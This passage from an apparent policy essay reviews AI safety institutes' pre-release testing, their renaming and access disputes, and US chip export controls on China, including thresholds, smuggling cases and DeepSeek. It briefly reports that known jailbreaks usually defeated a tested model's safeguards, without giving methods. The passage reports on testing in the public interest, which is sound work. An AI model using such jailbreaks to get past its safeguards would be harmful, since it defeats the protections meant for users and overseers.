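Soon after the deck came out, the two institutes ran the first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published their findings on 19 November 2024. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. They also tried to get past the model's safeguards.

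In the British institute's cyberattack tests, the model completed 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. The US institute used different tasks, on which the model scored lower than the best comparison model, 32.5% against 35%. The US institute also tested how well the model could improve other machine-learning systems. It averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 100% was the best human improvement. Both institutes found that known jailbreaks, which are methods of tricking a model, could usually defeat the version of the safeguards they tested.

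Two competent public bodies disagreed about whether the same model was ahead in cyber tests, which is a reason for common standards. The jailbreak results support government testing, since a company has less reason to publicize such a weakness. Neither institute could have stopped the release, and Anthropic began selling the model four weeks before the findings came out.

Standards and tests therefore depend on each other, and the institutes have done some of both. NIST's institute drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse while it was negotiating access to their models. Inspect gave other testers a common tool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. But they want it to do more to help private testing firms, by making Inspect an industry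 standard and setting requirements for certifying them. That would reduce the institute's dependence on early access, but the firms would still need someone to give them access to models.

### Paris and the new names

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Benaich and Chalmers had noted its new title, the AI Action Summit, and expected France to move the discussion from safety to the benefits of AI, which it did. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which also ended in a declaration without binding duties.

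Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, although the 2023 plan had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of its first tests. Its current research covers cyberattacks, safeguards, the control of misaligned systems and AI's ability to conduct AI research. It also still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can adapt. According to its GOV.UK page, the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister.

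The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the voluntary testing agreements and the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks are to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules it considers burdensome to American companies.

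The network planned at Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. It has survived the change of government in Washington, but in December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both institutes and the network have now dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain has also continued to make agreements with individual countries, and its AI Security Institute announced two in 2026, with Australia and Germany.

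### Access in 2026 and the missing British law

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

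The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer American position on international safety work. On 12 October the British government confirmed that its institute was testing the latest models. In August, US officials finalized the voluntary framework from Trump's June order, but they had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

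The debate in the 2024 deck was about testing's dependence on companies' goodwill. Since the events of 2026, British testing has also depended on the goodwill of the US government, which can interrupt it even when the companies are willing.

Benaich and Chalmers expected Britain to turn the voluntary commitments into law, though slowly. The Labour government had said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for the most powerful models, but no such law exists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this.

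In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is now considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. These measures could help after an incident or near miss, but they would not guarantee the institute access to models for testing.

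A frontier law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain might have helped in September, because it would have given companies a good reason to turn down an informal request from the White House. If the US had issued a binding order instead, companies would have had to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. Legislation would therefore give Britain, which has few frontier developers of its own, useful but limited power.

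### The forecast on global governance

The 2023 forecast on global governance deserved to be graded a hit. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* justifies the grade by pointing out that Bletchley and Seoul created no binding global system of enforcement. It doesn't mention the best counterexample, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that the US, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, a month before the report came out. The treaty slightly weakens the case for the hit but doesn't overturn it, because it had not entered into force and gives governments wide discretion over how to apply its principles to private companies.

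The assessment is weaker where it describes the Seoul commitments as "high-level". That term fits the leaders' declaration, but the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date. The number of companies with a framework then rose from three to twelve. Some might have written one anyway, as customers and regulators began to ask for them, but most of the new frameworks appeared close to the deadline, which suggests that the promise had some effect.

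Legislators have since built on those documents. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to supply a safety framework to the AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and they can be fined up to $1 million if they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and vague frameworks are hard to violate. Still, a large developer in California now breaks the law if it ignores the Seoul promise, which would have risked only criticism in 2025.

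## US chip restrictions on China and their effects

Export controls limit the chips on which a company can train a model, so they take effect earlier than the tests safety institutes run on finished models. The US first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It rewrote the restrictions a year later because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed two products to get around them.

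### The October 2023 rule

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A800 and H800 matched the A100 and H100 in computing speed on AI work, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600. Benaich and Chalmers put Nvidia's sales of the two chips to large Chinese AI laboratories at over $1 billion.

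The new rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review reported, so a slower link no longer exempted a chip. BIS also changed its measure of computing speed. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". BIS, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), conceded the point and adopted a new measure, total processing performance (TPP):

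TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula doubles MacTOPS. TPP is therefore the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, as manufacturers usually count them, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

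The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains the changes as a response to a workaround in which a buyer replaces one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. The two measures together define two tiers:

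| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips in either tier needed a licence for China, though sellers of lower-tier chips could use an exception if they notified BIS first. Export Compliance Daily quoted the agency as saying it wanted to restrict chips that the 2022 rule did not cover but that were still useful for training military AI.

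The TPP of the H100 and H800 is more than three times the upper threshold, while the A800's, at 4,992, only just exceeds it. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, and at that TPP it would need a performance density of 3.2 to enter the lower tier. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a licence.

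Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But her department did not restrict the H20 during the rest of her term.

### Why the H20 can beat the H100

Benaich and Chalmers write that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 "on reasoning tasks", which sounds like a claim about hard problems. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had published the same figure in November 2023, but for inference, which means running a trained model on any task.

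The H20's advantage comes from faster memory. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and then do a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them. When it serves only a few users, it spends most of its time waiting for data. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, 19% more than the H100's 3.35.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. The H20 can read all of them in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9, so a single user would get at most 57 tokens per second from the H20 and 48 from the H100. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 only half a millisecond. But a chip can serve many users with one reading of the parameters, while the arithmetic grows with every user. At about 44 simultaneous users, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as the H100's reading, and beyond that the H100 is faster. (This leaves out the memory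 that stores each user's conversation, which would extend the H20's lead.)

The 20% figure is therefore reasonable for a lightly loaded chip but not as a general comparison. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training, where the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast. TPP, the measure used in the 2023 rule, ignores memory speed. This weakness matters more for models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation while answering.

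### Rented and smuggled chips

Export controls normally apply when goods cross a border. A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Virginia receives only the results of its computation, so in 2024 it didn't need a licence. Benaich and Chalmers report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented H100s from Oracle in the US, and that Google and Microsoft had pitched their cloud services to large Chinese firms. The US government planned to make cloud companies report such customers but had no plan to ban the rentals. One argument for keeping them legal was that the US can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which it can't do once a chip is sold.

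That kind of control doesn't reach smuggled chips. The deck retells two smuggling cases, one of them reported by The Information, a technology news site. A Chinese electrical appliance maker ordered a cluster of 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian broker for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation, so the broker rented space in a data centre in Johor Bahru, near Singapore, and switched the servers on there. After the inspectors left, the servers went to China through Hong Kong.

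In the other case, a Hong Kong broker used shell companies to buy 4,800 H100s from Dell and Supermicro for $180 million and sold them to a Chinese buyer for $230 million. The broker paid $37,500 per chip and charged about $47,900, a markup of 28%. That raises a laboratory's costs but doesn't make the chips unaffordable. Quantity is a more serious limit, since the two deals together supplied 7,200 chips, less than half of the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

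Prosecutors have since brought cases of similar size. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, less than the Hong Kong broker's one sale. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. According to the prosecutors, people in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand.

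### DeepSeek and the o1 forecast

Benaich and Chalmers credit the rise of Chinese models "despite sanctions" to efficient use of computing power. They give two examples from DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou. Its mixture-of-experts design passes each token through only a small part of the model, and its multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the data the model stores about earlier text.

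DeepSeek's V3 model, released two months after the State of AI Report 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training. This is roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and an eleventh of the figure for the largest Llama 3.1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Because the links between these chips are slow, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, so the 2022 restriction reduced the computing power available for training.

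In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training its V3 model further to reason step by step. The State of AI Report 2024 had predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and the report's scorecard marks this prediction correct, based on three tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on AIME, a mathematics competition, 97.3% to 96.4% on the MATH-500 problems, and 49.2% to 48.9% on the software test SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 was clearly ahead, at 75.7% to 71.5%. The grade is fair, but "matched" is more accurate than "surpassed", and OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3.

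R1 is poor evidence about the 2023 rule, because the H800 was legal to buy until that rule took effect. It is better evidence about how the 2022 rule was drafted, since that rule let Nvidia sell China a chip with the full computing speed of the H100. Many commentators nevertheless took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

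Chinese laboratories have stayed close since then. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on a web development leaderboard. The State of AI Report notes that the model led on this one task, not in general.

### China's own chips

Sceptics had long warned that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. In comments on the 2022 rule, companies told BIS that the rule had already given Chinese suppliers a significant boost. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gaps in the market.

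Benaich and Chalmers found that China's effort to make its own AI chips was struggling. Huawei's Ascend 910B nearly matched Nvidia's A100 on paper, but four in five reportedly failed testing at the factory of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Each working chip was therefore expensive, and SMIC could make few of them.

Later reporting supports the figure. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, up from about 20% a year earlier. That increase alone would double a production line's output of usable chips. According to the same report, Huawei planned to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but in June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000. For comparison, the deck's forecast of $12 billion in H20 sales would equal a million chips at about $12,000 each.

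These numbers also overstate what Chinese factories had achieved on their own. Soon after the report came out, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B chip and found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei had obtained it through an intermediary. Since December 2024, the US has also restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need and that Chinese companies find hard to make.

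Ascend chips have also had quality problems in use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on them but went back to Nvidia's chips after persistent technical faults. It still planned to use Ascend chips for inference.

The slides also describe how SMIC's most advanced factory lost American supplies after letters from the Commerce Department. Benaich and Chalmers call the new limits on US investment in Chinese technology largely symbolic, because American investors had mostly left already.

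### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration first tightened the chip rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, needed an export licence. This closed the gap in the TPP measure. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

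In January 2026 the US relaxed its controls much further. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for more powerful chips, but it now reviews applications for eligible chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20, and faster memory than either.

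BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exports. An independent laboratory in the US must test every shipment, buyers must screen their own customers, and exporters must list remote users from China and seven other places. The computing power they export cannot exceed half of what they ship to American customers, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. There is also a 25% tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

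The conditions address the diversion of chips to the Chinese military and shortages in the US. They do little to limit what civilian Chinese laboratories can train, although limiting this was the main effect of the earlier rules.

The US has been just as inconsistent about export controls on AI models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. In May 2025, Trump's officials said they would not enforce it. In June 2026, a US directive applied export controls to AI models, and in November BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights.

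### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips outside China. In *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy chips, wherever they are. The guidance does not cover subsidiaries that rent chips from somebody else's data centre.

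A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

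The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. This requirement would have applied to the broker in Johor Bahru, although licensing also depends on honest paperwork.

ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle may still be legal. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and keeping a chip in an American data centre is none of these. BIS (2026) described the rule's target as data centres "in third countries". The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would control remote access itself. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Introl.

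The first signs of an effect appeared within days. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The same outlet reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October.

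### Whether the controls worked

Those who think the controls failed point out that Chinese laboratories are only months behind after four years of restrictions, and that they publish strong models anyone can download. The chip shortage gave these laboratories a reason to find methods that need less computing power, which they will keep even if the chips become available again. Nvidia lost sales that would have paid for research, and Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have had little reason to try its Ascend chips. On this view, the US accepted large losses for a small lead, which is a failure if the aim was a large and lasting one.

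Supporters of the controls can answer that American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers too, and that an efficient method is worth more to a company with more chips, so efficiency alone cannot close the gap. They can also point out that Chinese companies paid smugglers a premium for Nvidia's hardware and rented it abroad, which companies with enough chips of their own would not need to do. On this view, the controls looked weak because they had loopholes, and the reaction to the November rule shows the effect of closing one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the gap could reach nine months.

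There is strong evidence that Chinese laboratories are short of chips, some of it from the laboratories themselves. It is harder to show how much of the American lead the shortage explains. BIS also justified the 2022 rule by citing China's use of computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Public chatbot rankings do not measure whether the controls slowed these uses.

Better data on Chinese laboratories' computing power would help show whether the controls worked. If the laboratories trained competitive models with a small fraction of the American total, including rented and smuggled chips, the controls limited their hardware but not their results. If they had far more chips than the rules allowed, enforcement failed. The price of smuggled H100s would also help, since a markup well above 28% would mean that supply was tightening.

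The effect of the November rule can also be judged by comparing laboratories. Moonshot depends on data centres abroad, while others have older stocks of Nvidia chips or use Huawei's. If the laboratories that rent data centres abroad fall behind over the next year and the others don't, the chip rules are the likely cause.

While the US has restricted chips, OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers have long relied on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources attributed part of the delay to safeguards against distillation and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027.
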